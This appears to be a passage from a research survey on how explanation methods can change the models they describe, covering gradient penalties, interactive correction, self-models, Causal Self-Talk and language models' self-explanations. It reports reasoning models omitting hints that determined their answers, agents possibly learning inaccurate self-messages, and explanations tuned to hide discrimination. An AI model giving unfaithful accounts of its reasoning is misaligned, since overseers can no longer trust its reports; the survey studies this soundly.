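| Largest gradient, by upper bound | 85.4% | 71.5% | 82.7% | 82.3% |

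On skin lesions, the original penalty raised worst-group accuracy by 11 percentage points but lowered average accuracy by more than nine. Ghitu and colleagues argue that the original method needs a strong penalty on all the weights, which also makes it harder for the model to learn from the relevant features. Their versions raised both worst-group and average accuracy, except that sampling lowered average accuracy on plants. Some results varied a lot between runs. For example, the original penalty's worst-group accuracy on plants had a standard deviation of about 21 points.

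Other explanation methods can supply the training signal. *Explainability-Guided Defense* (2026) uses LIME during training to reduce a network's reliance on misleading features. It reports better resistance to inputs designed to fool the network, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

After this kind of training, a small gradient is weaker evidence that the model ignores a feature, because the training directly reduces that gradient. A better check is to change the feature and see whether the output changes, as with the random grey squares.

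### Users who correct explanations

A penalty requires someone to know which features are irrelevant. In explanatory interactive learning, users can find this out from the explanations. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) introduced a method called CAIPI, which works in a loop:

1. The program picks a case and shows the user the model's prediction with an explanation from LIME.
2. The user corrects the label if it is wrong. If the label is right but the explanation includes irrelevant features, the user marks those features.
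3. The program makes copies of the case in which the marked features have different values but the label stays the same.
4. The program adds the copies to the training data, retrains the model and picks another case.

If LIME attributes a correct refusal to the applicant's postcode, for example, the program adds copies of the application with other postcodes, all labelled "refuse". Because the method changes the training data rather than the loss, it works with any kind of model. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes feedback like this as a way to adapt "the explanator and thus the explanandum", meaning the explaining system and, through it, the thing it explains.

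Schramowski and colleagues tried CAIPI on pictures of clothes with patches that indicated the correct label in training but not in testing. One altered copy per training image raised test accuracy from 48% to 82%, and three copies raised it to 85%. Training accuracy fell from 97% to 93% with one copy and 92% with three. A program simulated the user and always gave complete and correct feedback, so results with real users would probably be worse.

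Researchers worked with a plant biologist on a network that recognised a fungal disease in sugar beet leaves. The network used hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than ordinary photographs, and it was right 99% of the time. But Grad-CAM showed that it recognised infected leaves by the nutrient jelly underneath them, even when the leaves had visible spots. The biologist decided that the network should never use the background, and the researchers retrained it with a penalty on gradients in the background.

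Accuracy on the original kind of image fell to 95%, and the network now used the spots. The researchers then replaced the background in the test images with average values from whole images. The original network's accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance, while the corrected network's was 82%. With average values from the background alone, the original network scored 81% and the corrected one 87%, so the size of the correction's benefit depends heavily on the replacement. With ordinary colour images, the researchers could not make a network ignore the background completely.

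The same penalty lowered accuracy from 78% to 73% on photographs in which only the horses had a text tag. Some of that loss presumably came from no longer using the tag as a shortcut, since it helped to identify horses in that dataset.

Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes both the explanations and the corrections are right. If LIME leaves out a feature the model relies on, as it did with the flower measurements, the user has nothing to correct. If LIME wrongly includes a feature the model ignores, the altered copies should do little harm. But a biologist who marked real symptoms as irrelevant would teach the network to ignore them.

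Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, tested whether the order of a model's mistakes affects the quality of people's corrections. Across two experiments, 713 people saw blurred photographs with a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, the box was right for 60% of the photographs, but some people saw most of the mistakes early and others late. The corrections were generally good, and the order had only small and inconsistent effects on them. That is encouraging, but correcting an explanation of a medical scan takes expertise that finding a face does not.

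*Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) describes a similar loop that runs without a user. A program looks for parts of an image whose removal would shift the classifier's prediction towards another label, replaces them, and trains the classifier on the altered image.

### Training a model so that explanations agree

Schwarzschild and colleagues tried to reduce the disagreement between explanation methods by changing the model. Their loss has two parts:

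$$L=(1-\lambda)\times\text{prediction error}+\lambda\times\text{disagreement}$$

The disagreement between plain gradients and Integrated Gradients is low when their attributions have similar relative sizes and rank the features in a similar order. The easiest way to make the two methods agree may be to give the model nearly the same slope along the whole path that Integrated Gradients follows, as in a linear model.

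On housing data, this training raised the share of feature pairs for which the two methods agreed about which feature mattered more from 87% to 96%. Agreement between LIME and SmoothGrad, which played no part in the training, rose from 56% to 79%. On electricity data, the training lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. The training also made the models more linear, but making models more linear by keeping their weights small hardly improved agreement.

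Explanations might also agree because they have all become uninformative. To check this, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features to the electricity data. LIME ranked at least one of them among the top five features in 11.8% of cases with ordinary training and 9.1% with agreement training. The explanations could therefore still be used to separate useful features from noise, though this doesn't show that they ranked the useful features correctly. The new agreement also doesn't show which of the earlier, conflicting explanations was right, because the methods are now explaining a different model.

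### Choosing a model by its explanations

When nobody knows which features are misleading, Ross and colleagues suggest training several models that rely on different ones. The program trains a model, finds the features with the largest gradients and penalises the next model for relying on them. An expert then compares the explanations and picks a model. With the flower and tumour data, the first model relied heavily on the flower measurements and did badly on test records without them. Later models were less accurate in training but more accurate on those test records. The method doesn't reliably avoid shortcuts. With the handwritten digits, the second model avoided the grey squares, but the last one started using them again in some cases.

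Explanations can also affect which finished model a developer chooses. If a lender has several equally accurate versions of a credit model and picks one because its SHAP chart will look better to a regulator, the explanations have influenced which weights the lender uses, even though the training loss didn't include them. The choice doesn't reduce overall accuracy, but some applicants might have received a different decision from another version.

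In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou distinguish between changing a model or its data to get a more convenient explanation and choosing which explanation to show. Only the first changes the model. The possible motives they list are avoiding liability, promoting the provider's beliefs and increasing profit. They note that a company could alter a discriminatory model so that its explanations look harmless but its decisions still discriminate.

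### People who change their data

An applicant can't change a lender's weights, but she can change what she puts on her next application. Vo, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, study this kind of response. In their main example, an insurer quotes a driver a premium and explains it. The driver can then make a change, such as buying a safer car, and apply again. If $g$ is the insurer's model, $x_0$ describes the driver now and $c$ is the cost of the change, her benefit from moving to $x$ is

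$$u(x)=-g(x)-c(x_0,x)$$

If she sees only a simplified model $f$, she will choose the change that looks best according to $f$. Vo and colleagues prove that this can be safe for every possible cost only if

$$f(x_0)-f(x)\le g(x_0)-g(x)$$

for every $x$ that would really lower her premium. In other words, the simplified model must not exaggerate the saving.

For example, suppose the premium is $g(x)=x^4-x^2+1$, a formula Vo and colleagues use in a simulation, and the driver is at $x=0.5$, where her premium is 0.8125. The slope there is −0.5, so a straight-line explanation predicts that moving to $x=1.5$ would save her 0.5. If a change of size $d$ costs her $0.25d^2$, this move looks like her best choice, with a net gain of 0.25. But the premium actually starts to rise at about $x=0.71$, and at $x=1.5$ she would pay 3.8125.

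In a simulation of 100 people, following LIME's explanations left 95% worse off, compared with 49% for explanations that used a quadratic approximation. These figures don't show how often real people would be misled, because the simulated people trusted the explanation completely and the formula curves steeply.

The insurer can avoid the problem by recommending one specific change and stating the premium that would follow, as a counterfactual explanation does. The driver can then compare the saving with what the change would cost her, and do nothing if it isn't worth it. The stated premium is guaranteed only if the insurer keeps its model, or at least its quote, until she applies again.

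The first condition for non-influence still holds after responses like these, because the model gives the same output for the same input. The explanation changes which input the person submits. The second condition fails if the company then retrains the model on the new applications, since the explanations helped produce that data.

A true explanation can become out of date when people act on it and the model is retrained. Suppose a lender approves only northern applicants because 450 of 500 repay, compared with 50 of 500 in the south, and truthfully tells southern applicants that it rejected them because of their postcode. If 225 southerners who wouldn't repay start using a relative's northern address, the share of applicants with northern addresses who repay falls from 90% to 62%. A model retrained on the new applications would probably rely less on postcodes, so the old explanation would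 no longer describe it.

Vo and colleagues also propose training the model and the recommendations together. The program predicts how people will respond to a recommendation, and adjusts the model and the recommendations to reduce the model's prediction errors. In a test on German credit data with simulated applicants, the combined training reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances two kinds of error) of 0.90, compared with 0.84 to 0.86 when the method for choosing recommendations was fixed in advance. However, only 84% of the applicants followed the recommendations from the combined training, while all of them followed those from the fixed methods.

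In this experiment, letting explanations influence the model made the lender's predictions more accurate. This may be partly because the program learns to steer people towards cases that the model predicts well, which Vo and colleagues observed in a similar simulation of insurance pricing. Each recommendation can still be accurate, because the applicant gets the score the lender promised. But there may have been an easier way for her to get approved, and this kind of training gives the lender no reason to tell her about it.

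## Agents that use a model of themselves

LIME, SHAP and similar tools give an outsider a simplified model of a classifier, but an agent could also keep such a model of itself. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of how people explain things to each other, proposes that an agent keep a second, more abstract model of its own decision-making "merely for the purpose of explanation". This kind of simplified model is called a self-model.

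Miller imagines a program that labels pictures of arthropods. A user asks why it labelled one picture "spider" instead of "beetle". Miller thinks the answer would be hard to get directly from the algorithm that chose the label. A companion model could record that the program had counted eight legs, and that spiders have eight while beetles have six. If the user then asked where the program got the rule that spiders have eight legs, the companion model would also need information about training, because the answer is that almost all the eight-legged animals in the training pictures were labelled "spider".

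The companion may be only an approximation. Miller would consider giving even a decision tree a companion, since a model that people can read may not store information in the form they need to answer their questions.

If the program consults the companion only to answer users, deleting the companion would not change any label, so it would meet both conditions for leaving the classifier unchanged. An agent's self-model does not meet both conditions if the agent uses it to make decisions, or if training on the self-model changes the weights behind those decisions.

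### A description that becomes accurate

The lending model illustrates what can happen when an agent acts on a description of itself. Let $f$ be the lender's score and $g$ the equal-weight linear fit to it. For all four kinds of applicant, $g$ is wrong by 0.25.

Suppose the lender is an automated agent that moves its scores towards this description in every round:

$$f_{\text{new}}=(1-\lambda)f+\lambda g$$

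The agent then fits a new linear model to its new scores. The result is always the same $g$, because the best linear fit to a mixture of $f$ and $g$ is the same mixture of their best linear fits, and the best linear fit to each of them is $g$. The description therefore stays fixed while the scores move towards it. With $\lambda=1/2$, the gap halves each round:

| Income | Debt | Original score | After round 1 | After round 2 | Description |
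|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | low | 1 | 0.875 | 0.8125 | 0.75 |
| high | high | 0 | 0.125 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| low | low | 0 | 0.125 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| low | high | 0 | −0.125 | −0.1875 | −0.25 |
| Gap in every row | | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | |

After ten rounds the gap is about 0.0002, so an auditor who checked the description then would correctly find it almost perfect. This would not be evidence that the description was accurate at the start, because the agent made it accurate by changing the scores.

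Meanwhile, the lender gradually stops following its original rule, which required high income and low debt together. At first, low debt adds 1 to a person's score if their income is high and nothing if it is low. After two rounds it adds 0.625 and 0.375, and eventually it adds almost exactly 0.5 in both cases.

Someone who looked only at approvals might miss the loop's effect. If the lender approves everyone who scores above 0.5, the loop never changes a decision. But with a cut-off of 0.2, the lender starts approving people with only one of the two features after the third round, when their score reaches about 0.22.

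The loop would work just as well with a worse description. If the agent kept moving its scores towards the rule "approve if income is high", without refitting, the score of an applicant with high income and high debt would rise from 0 to 0.5 and then 0.75. The lender would gradually stop considering debt, and the income rule would become correct.

Nobody is likely to build a lender like this. But researchers have built agents in which a self-description affects decisions, training or both.

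### Messages that an agent has to use

*Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz, 2022) describes an agent trained to act on its own messages. The agent moves through a simulated 3D building with a middle room and four outer rooms. Each outer room contains an identical duck with one of four tags, such as "dax" or "gavagai". The agent is told which duck to collect, but it can read a tag only by entering the room and looking at the duck.

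Touching any duck ends the trial, and the agent earns a reward if it touched the right one. The agent then starts again in the middle room with a new instruction. The ducks usually keep their tags, but the program has a 10% chance of shuffling the tags before each new trial. To do well, the agent has to remember where the tags are and notice when they have moved.

To find out what such an agent has stored, researchers often train a decoder, a small network that turns the agent's memory into a readable statement. Here the decoder outputs which room each tag is in. This shows that the information is in memory, but not that the agent uses it. A decoder might likewise recover an applicant's age from a lender's network even if age had no effect on her score.

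An obvious fix is to feed the decoder's message back to the agent as an input. The message can then affect behaviour, but training gives the agent little incentive to use it, because its memory already contains the same information. Roy and colleagues therefore took the memory away at some points in training:

1. The agent turns its current memory into a message about where the tags are.
2. The training program replaces that memory with the one the agent had at the start of the episode.
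3. The agent combines the old memory with the message and its next observation.
4. The program trains the agent to do well from there. What it learned earlier in the episode is now available only through the message.

In symbols, the agent normally updates its memory $m_t$ using the next observation $x_{t+1}$ and the message $z_t$. After a reset, the update is

$$m_{t+1}=f_\theta([x_{t+1},z_t],\,m_0)$$

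where $m_0$ is the memory from the start of the episode.

Roy and colleagues tried three ways of defining "doing well". In the reinforcement learning version, the program reset the agent's memory during live play, with a 3% chance at each step, and the agent learned from the rewards it collected afterwards. The other two versions used recordings of earlier play. In one, the agent had to choose the same actions after a reset as it would have chosen with its full memory. In the other, it had to reconstruct the full memory.

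They also trained the messages to match the true locations of the tags, so strictly speaking, a message is a prediction about the building. It describes the agent only in the sense that it must be based entirely on the agent's memory.

All the versions did about equally well on a simple accuracy check. When the agent was in the middle room, Roy and colleagues compared the room the message gave for the requested duck with the room the agent visited next. Even an ordinary decoder, which has no effect on the agent, can pass this check.

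The methods differed on the test of influence. At the start of each trial, the researchers inserted a message that gave a random room as the requested duck's location, and measured how often the agent went there. With the ordinary decoder, the message could have no effect. Agents trained with the message fed back but without memory resets went to the named room only slightly more often than chance, while agents trained with any of the three versions of Causal Self-Talk went there much more often.

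Those messages listed the rooms for all four tags in a fixed format. When Roy and colleagues used a sentence about a single tag instead, the effects were weaker. Reinforcement learning still worked best and copying actions worked moderately well, but reconstructing the memory either disrupted learning or gave the message little influence.

When the program shuffled the tags before every trial, agents trained with Causal Self-Talk could also use correct inserted messages to find the right duck and earn rewards.

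An inserted message worked only if the researchers also reset the agent's memory. The results show that the agent can act on a message when it has little else to go on, but not how much it relies on its messages in normal operation, when its memory holds the same information. Resetting to the start of the episode also requires each message to contain everything that matters, which Roy and colleagues say is unrealistic in more complex environments. They suggest resetting to more recent memories instead.

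They also warn that reinforcement learning may have worked so well because accurate messages earned more reward in this task. That won't always be true, and when it isn't, an agent trained only on reward could learn to send itself useful but inaccurate messages.

### Explanations that a critic can use

Stammer, Friedrich and colleagues, in *Learning by Self-Explaining*, use explanations only while the model is training. Their system has a learner, which does the task, and an internal critic, which judges the learner's explanations. Training has four steps:

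1. **Fit.** The program trains the learner on the task, such as recognising handwritten digits.
2. **Explain.** An explanation method produces an explanation for each of the learner's predictions.
3. **Reflect.** The critic tests how useful the explanations are for the same task.
4. **Revise.** The program trains the learner again, using both the original task and the critic's feedback.

The last three steps can repeat. When training ends, the learner makes predictions without the critic.

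In the version for digits and X-rays, the explanations are attribution maps and the critic is a second image network. The critic receives a map and tries to name the class of the original image. The learner then trains on a combined loss,

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda L_{\text{explanation}}$$

where the second term is the critic's error. The learner therefore improves its loss by producing maps from which the critic can tell the right answer.

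A version for bird photographs uses rules instead of maps. The learner first identifies features such as wing colour, then gives explanations such as "this is a bluebird because it is small and has blue wings". The critic ranks several candidate explanations by how well they fit the images, and the learner trains towards the best one.

Stammer and colleagues compared these systems with the same learners trained in the ordinary way:

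| Task | Ordinary training | Learning by Self-Explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1,200 training images | 89.8% | 91.6% |
| Digits, all 60,000 images | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| Chest X-rays, all 78,000 images | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Birds, 150 training images | 87.1% | 93.1% |
| Digits with misleading grey squares | 63.5% | 79.0% |

The gains were larger on average with limited training data, but they disappeared when there was too little. With only 30 bird photographs, accuracy fell from 66.0% to 63.8%, although the results varied a lot between runs. When Stammer and colleagues replaced the critic with one that guessed at random, accuracy returned to about the level of ordinary training.

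The grey squares are the same kind of shortcut that Ross and colleagues had used. The improvement with the squares is surprising because the critic had no instruction to ignore them, and both the learner and the critic received only misleading images.

The method failed badly with another shortcut, in which each digit had its own colour during training and a random colour during testing. An attribution map can show that a pixel mattered, but not whether its colour or its position mattered, so a network that used colour could produce the same map as one that used shape. When the critic had a separate set of images without the misleading colours, Learning by Self-Explaining reached only 46.0%, compared with 87.2% for ordinary training that included those images.

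The critic's feedback changed the explanations a great deal. A simple linear classifier could identify a digit from its attribution map 12.3% of the time before the feedback, which is close to guessing, and 99.9% of the time afterwards.

The training directly rewards this result, so it is less impressive than it looks. A learner could also make its maps easy to classify by giving each digit its own pattern, regardless of what led to the prediction. Stammer and colleagues try to prevent this by training the learner on the task and the explanations together.

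They also tested comprehensiveness and sufficiency on the digits by removing the pixels that the maps ranked high or low. The comprehensiveness score, where higher is better, rose from −1.3 to 16.5, and the sufficiency score, where lower is better, fell from 23.1 to −0.2. The new maps seem to identify pixels that the revised learner uses. But the critic's feedback changed the learner as well as the maps, so the new maps are not better descriptions of the original learner.

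### Predicting one's own activity

A self-model can change a network even if no critic judges it and no decision depends on it. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to classify inputs and, at the same time, to predict the activity of some of their own internal units. The loss was

$$L=w_c L_c+\frac{w_s}{n}\lVert\hat a-a\rVert^2$$

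Here $L_c$ is the classification error, $a$ lists the activity of the $n$ chosen units, and $\hat a$ is the network's prediction of $a$. The weights $w_c$ and $w_s$ set how much each term counts. Since both $\hat a$ and $a$ depend on the network, training can lower the second term by improving the predictions or by making the units easier to predict.

The researchers expected this to make the networks simpler. They tested it on handwritten digits, small colour photographs and film reviews, with ten runs of each version. They measured complexity in two ways. One was the spread of the weights in the final layer, because a narrower spread usually means more weights are close to zero. The other was the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), which measures how many parameters a trained network effectively uses. Before measuring, they removed the outputs that made the self-predictions, so that all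 the networks had the same structure.

Self-prediction reduced both measures on all three tasks. Premakumar and colleagues plot the reductions without stating percentages. The RLCT generally fell further as they made self-prediction count for more in training. The spread of the final weights did the same for reviews and mostly for digits. For photographs, the spread was narrower with self-prediction than without it, but didn't keep shrinking as self-prediction counted for more.

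Accuracy mostly stayed the same or fell slightly, though it rose slightly on film reviews. However, when self-prediction had a weight of 20 or 50, the two smallest digit networks (64 and 128 hidden units) largely failed to learn the digits, and their RLCT values were not meaningful.

The term "self-modelling" may suggest more than these networks do. In the digit and review networks, the final layer predicts the layer directly below it, which is also its input, so it could make almost perfect predictions by copying that input. The study also compared self-predicting networks only with networks that had no extra task, so a different extra task might have simplified the networks as much. The RLCT is also hard to estimate in practice, and Premakumar and colleagues chose the settings for their estimates partly by judging the shape of curves.

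Self-prediction can change a network without contributing to its decisions. For example, suppose one hidden unit multiplies an input of 1 by a weight $w=2$, giving an activity of $a=2$. A separate output predicts this activity by multiplying it by $v=0.5$, which gives 1. The squared error is 1, and its gradients are −4 for $v$ and 1 for $w$.

With a learning rate of 0.1, one training step raises $v$ to 0.9 and lowers $w$ to 1.9. The prediction improves, but the hidden unit's activity falls from 2 to 1.9, so every decision that uses this unit may change. The self-prediction affects those decisions because the two tasks share the weight $w$, even though the self-prediction is not an input to any of them.

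The gradient reaches $w$ through both the target and the prediction. Lowering the activity makes the target easier to reach, which contributes 2 to the gradient, but it also lowers a prediction that is already too low, which contributes −1. A developer can block both routes by treating the activity as a fixed number when training the self-prediction. The step then raises $v$ to 0.9 as before but leaves $w$ at 2. Blocking only the route through the target would leave a gradient of −1 and raise $w$ to 2.1.

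With both routes blocked, the network can still learn to predict itself, but doing so no longer changes the weights the classifier uses. The simplifying effect Premakumar and colleagues found should then disappear. Roy and colleagues note that developers can block gradients from decoders this way but often don't, because the extra training signal helps the main network learn.

### Predicting one's own attention

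If self-prediction makes a network more regular, the network might also be easier for other networks to predict. A post about the same experiments, *self prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, suggests that this could help systems cooperate. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (Farrell, Ziman and Graziano, 2024) tests the idea with attention, the component that weights the parts of an input. According to the theory behind this work, the human brain keeps an attention schema, a simplified model of its own attention, which helps it control attention and understand other people.

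Each of their image networks with a schema has an extra module that predicts the network's final pattern of attention and helps produce that pattern by switching off some attention scores. Training puts 95% of the weight on the main task and 5% on predicting attention. The schema can therefore affect the network both through shared training and directly when the network classifies an image.

In the main experiment, the researchers recorded a sending network's attention while it classified photographs, then scrambled half of the records. A receiving network, which had already learned to classify other photographs, then learned to tell the real records from the scrambled ones. Only its final part could change during this training. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

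| | Receiver with schema | Receiver without schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Sender without schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

A schema in the sender made much more difference than one in the receiver. Schemas did not significantly affect accuracy on the photographs themselves or how well a network learned a second set. Farrell and colleagues conclude that the benefit is specific to judging attention and doesn't come from having a more complex network.

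But the senders with a schema also switch some attention scores off completely, and the researchers recorded the scores after this step. Scrambling may be easier to spot in these records simply because they contain many zeros. The comparison networks had neither the switches nor the self-prediction, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two helped. A network that kept the switches but didn't learn to predict its own attention would be a better comparison.

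In another experiment, two networks coloured in a picture together. On each turn, each network chose pixels without seeing the other's choice. They shared a reward that grew with the number of newly coloured pixels and shrank when their choices overlapped. The average reward was 2.04 when both networks had schemas, 1.91 when only one did and 1.76 when neither did.

In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema gradually chose more pixels, while its partner kept choosing few. Farrell and colleagues take this as a sign that a network with a schema is easier for its partner to predict. It might also mean that one network had learned to leave most of the colouring to the other, which would reduce overlap without either making better predictions.

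### Networks that test their own parts

None of these networks learns about itself by experiment. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, August 2026) describes a system that switches off parts of a network, measures how much the output changes and learns to predict the effect of changes it hasn't tried.

The self-model is a separate program that uses a standard method based on decision trees to learn from the record of these tests. In this respect it resembles a post-hoc explanation model, except that the tests perturb the network's components instead of its inputs. It is a self-model because the system can use the program's predictions to choose further changes to the network.

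Testing components one at a time can be misleading, because the effect of removing one may depend on another. If $c(I)$ is the effect of an intervention $I$, the interaction between components $i$ and $j$ is

$$J_{ij}=c(\{i,j\})-c(\{i\})-c(\{j\})$$

A positive $J$ means that either component can substitute for the other, and a negative $J$ means that the two work only together. For example, suppose an applicant has high income and low debt, and the effect of removing a feature is the drop in her score. Under the lender's rule, removing either feature or both lowers the score by 1, so $J=1-1-1=-1$. Under the rule "approve if income is high or debt is low", removing one feature has no effect but removing both lowers the score by 1, so $J=1$.

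Tomaszewski built an artificial network with 24 components. He knew their roles, but the self-model had no access to that information. The self-model found the correct sign for 58 of 60 pairs in which one component could replace the other. For pairs whose components worked only together, like the lender's income and debt checks, it found the correct sign 18.3% of the time.

The self-model's average error on untested pairs fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148 as the number of tested pairs rose from 4 to 56. In a later experiment, Tomaszewski shuffled the results so that they no longer matched the pairs that had produced them. The error was 0.0740 with the shuffled results and 0.0138 with the unshuffled ones. The self-model had therefore learned which changes had which effects, not just the typical size of an effect.

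He then tested whether using the self-model led to better choices. In each trial, the system had to switch off one of six pairs of components while doing as little damage as possible. Each choice was scored by its regret, from 0 for the best option to 1 for the worst. The system had the same self-model in two conditions, but in one it ignored the model and chose at random. Any difference in regret between the conditions must therefore come from using the model's predictions.

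| How the system chose | All trials | Replaceable pairs | Pairs that work only together | Ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored the self-model | 0.383 | | | |
| Used the self-model | 0.261 | 0.012 | 0.561 | 0.211 |
| Added up the effects of single components | 0.286 | 0.329 | 0.522 | 0.006 |

Using the self-model was clearly better than ignoring it, but not significantly better than a simple rule of adding the measured effects of the two components in each pair and choosing the pair with the lowest total. The self-model did much better than this rule when one component could replace the other, but much worse on ordinary pairs.

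The results on image networks were also mixed. Tomaszewski used a self-model to choose which components to duplicate as protection against damage, and compared this with choosing the best repair the system had actually tried. On pictures of clothes, the self-model raised the damaged network's accuracy by 0.55 percentage points. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the difference over 82 runs was only 0.03 points and could easily have been due to chance. Dropout, a common training method that randomly switches units off, beat the self-model on CIFAR-10 by 4.4 points.

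## Language models that explain their own answers

When asked why it gave an answer, a large language model will almost always produce a reason. This self-explanation needs no separate program and usually reads well, but as with LIME or SHAP, a sensible-looking reason may not be one the model used.

### Before the answer or after it

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates probabilities for the next token from all the text so far, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Whichever comes first, the answer or its explanation, can therefore affect the other.

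Suppose a lender asks a language model to assess an applicant with high income and high debt. If the model writes "Refuse" and then adds that her debts are high, the explanation can't have affected the refusal. If it writes about her debts first, that sentence becomes part of the input it uses to produce the refusal. Such written reasoning, often called a chain of thought, can shape the answer, so it doesn't meet the first condition for leaving a decision unchanged. An explanation written after the answer meets the condition for that answer, but it can still affect what the model writes later in the conversation.

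Advait Sarkar argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) that a model asked to explain an answer generates the explanation in the same way as any other text, and that nothing in this process makes the explanation reflect how the model produced the answer. He suggests calling such texts "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they seem to explain, but he thinks they can still prompt users to think critically.

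The argument shows that a self-explanation can be inaccurate, not that it must be. While writing its explanation, a language model can still draw on the internal values it calculated for the question and the answer, but researchers have to test whether it does.

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can also leave out what influenced that answer. A common test is to add a hint such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question and check whether the model answers differently without it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, cite a study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models failed to mention such hints even when the hints had determined their answers. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, cite a case with no planted hint, in which a model may answer "yes" both when asked if X is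 greater than Y and when asked if Y is greater than X. In their own experiments with reasoning models, they found that the causes of many behaviours were hard to predict even from the written reasoning.

Training can make models mention hints more reliably, but the improvement may not carry over to other questions. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method that gained 35 percentage points on questions with hints but only 2 on a more general set.

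Written reasoning is still useful. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that found it informative enough in practice to help explain what models do. If a model's reasoning mentions an applicant's debt but not her postcode, that is some evidence that the debt mattered, but much weaker evidence that the postcode didn't.

### Naming a change that would alter the answer

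One way to test a self-explanation is to ask the model for a counterfactual, such as "I would have approved her if her income had been £45,000", and then give it the altered case. Mayne and colleagues tested seven language models this way, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The models predicted whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a house cost over $1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease.

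Each task had only two to four features, and the datasets contained every combination of their values, between 1,600 and 1,936 cases. The researchers could therefore collect a model's prediction for every possible case and find the smallest change that would reverse any given one. They checked whether each counterfactual was valid, meaning that it really reversed the prediction, and how much larger it was than necessary:

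$$\text{excess distance}=d(z,z')-d(z,z_M)$$

Here $z$ is the original case, $z'$ is the model's counterfactual and $z_M$ is the closest case with the other prediction. The distance $d$ runs from 0 to 1. Suppose income is the only feature and ranges from £0 to £100,000. If an applicant earns £30,000 and the cut-off is £45,000, the smallest change that flips the prediction has a distance of 0.15. If the model's counterfactual is £95,000, its distance is 0.65 and its excess distance is 0.5.

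The models gave one set of counterfactuals with no instruction about size, and another when told to make the smallest change that would work:

| | No instruction about size | Told to make the smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Valid counterfactuals on the income task, average of seven models | 97.1% | 36.3% |
| Exactly the smallest valid change, average over all tasks | 2.9% | 14.9% |
| Valid counterfactuals from o3 | 100% | about 40% |
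| Excess distance of o3's valid counterfactuals, by task | 0.16 to 0.50 | 0.01 to 0.02 |

Without the instruction, the models often made changes so large that they were bound to work. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it gave the largest possible house, with the most rooms and floors, 46% of the time. That answer is valid, but a reader learns almost nothing from it about where o3's prediction changes. With the instruction, most of the changes were too small to alter the prediction. These errors are worse, because a patient might lower her blood pressure by the stated amount and find that the model still predicts heart disease.

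Mayne and colleagues found that random variation in the predictions wasn't the main problem, since 91.4% of one model's failed counterfactuals on the income task still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Arithmetic wasn't the main problem either, at least for the strongest models. When o3 had to pick the closest of four cases, it was right every time.

A more likely cause is that the models don't try to predict their own behaviour. In 30 samples of its written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 70B compared distances correctly but often reasoned as if the decision were made by another system that it couldn't test. Telling it to predict its own answers step by step raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

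These models are now well behind the best ones, so the exact figures may be out of date. But the more capable models in the study didn't do clearly better than the weaker ones. The study involved no training, and each altered case went to the model in a new conversation, so asking for explanations didn't change the decisions they described. An ordinary search program with access to the model would have found the smallest change every time by trying the cases.

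### What the reports alone can't show

Even a model whose explanations were always right might not be reporting on its own internal state. *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026) gives a short argument for this. Let $R$ be the model's report, $C$ the context, $D$ any examples in the prompt and $I$ a named change to the model's internal state $H$. Observers can only see how often each report occurs:

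$$P(R\mid C,D,I)$$

Suppose one mechanism uses $H$ to produce its reports. For any fixed $I$, a second mechanism that does not use $H$ could draw its reports from the same probabilities for every combination of $C$ and $D$, so no amount of observation would distinguish the two.

For example, two versions of a lending model could each have an internal debt check. The first outputs "I refused because of debt" when an applicant fails the check. The second ignores the check and outputs the same sentence whenever the application lists high debt. The two give identical explanations as long as the check works normally. If an engineer disables the check, only the second version still gives debt as the reason.

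The argument doesn't establish how likely the second kind of mechanism is. A model would need a very good description of its own habits to imitate the first kind across many unfamiliar cases. But the argument means that researchers who want to know where a report comes from have to change the internal state and see whether the report changes.

### Injected concepts

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, applied a method called concept injection to nine of Anthropic's Claude models. To represent the concept "all caps", for example, Lindsey recorded a model's activations (the values its internal units take) on a prompt in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control prompt. Adding the difference to the model's activations in another conversation injects the concept without mentioning it in the text.

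Researchers told the model in the prompt that they might inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one. After the all-caps injection, Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought about loudness or shouting. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, detecting and naming the concept about 20% of the time when it was injected at a suitable strength and layer. With nothing injected, the models made no false reports in 100 trials, so they were not saying yes at random, though the true rate of false reports could be as high as about 3%.

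The models also reported the injection before they had written anything that gave the concept away, so they couldn't have worked it out by reading their own text. Lindsey requires this for introspection, and also requires that the report be accurate and depend on the state it describes. A fourth requirement, for which Lindsey has only indirect evidence, is that the model internally represents the fact that it is in that state, instead of just turning the state into words.

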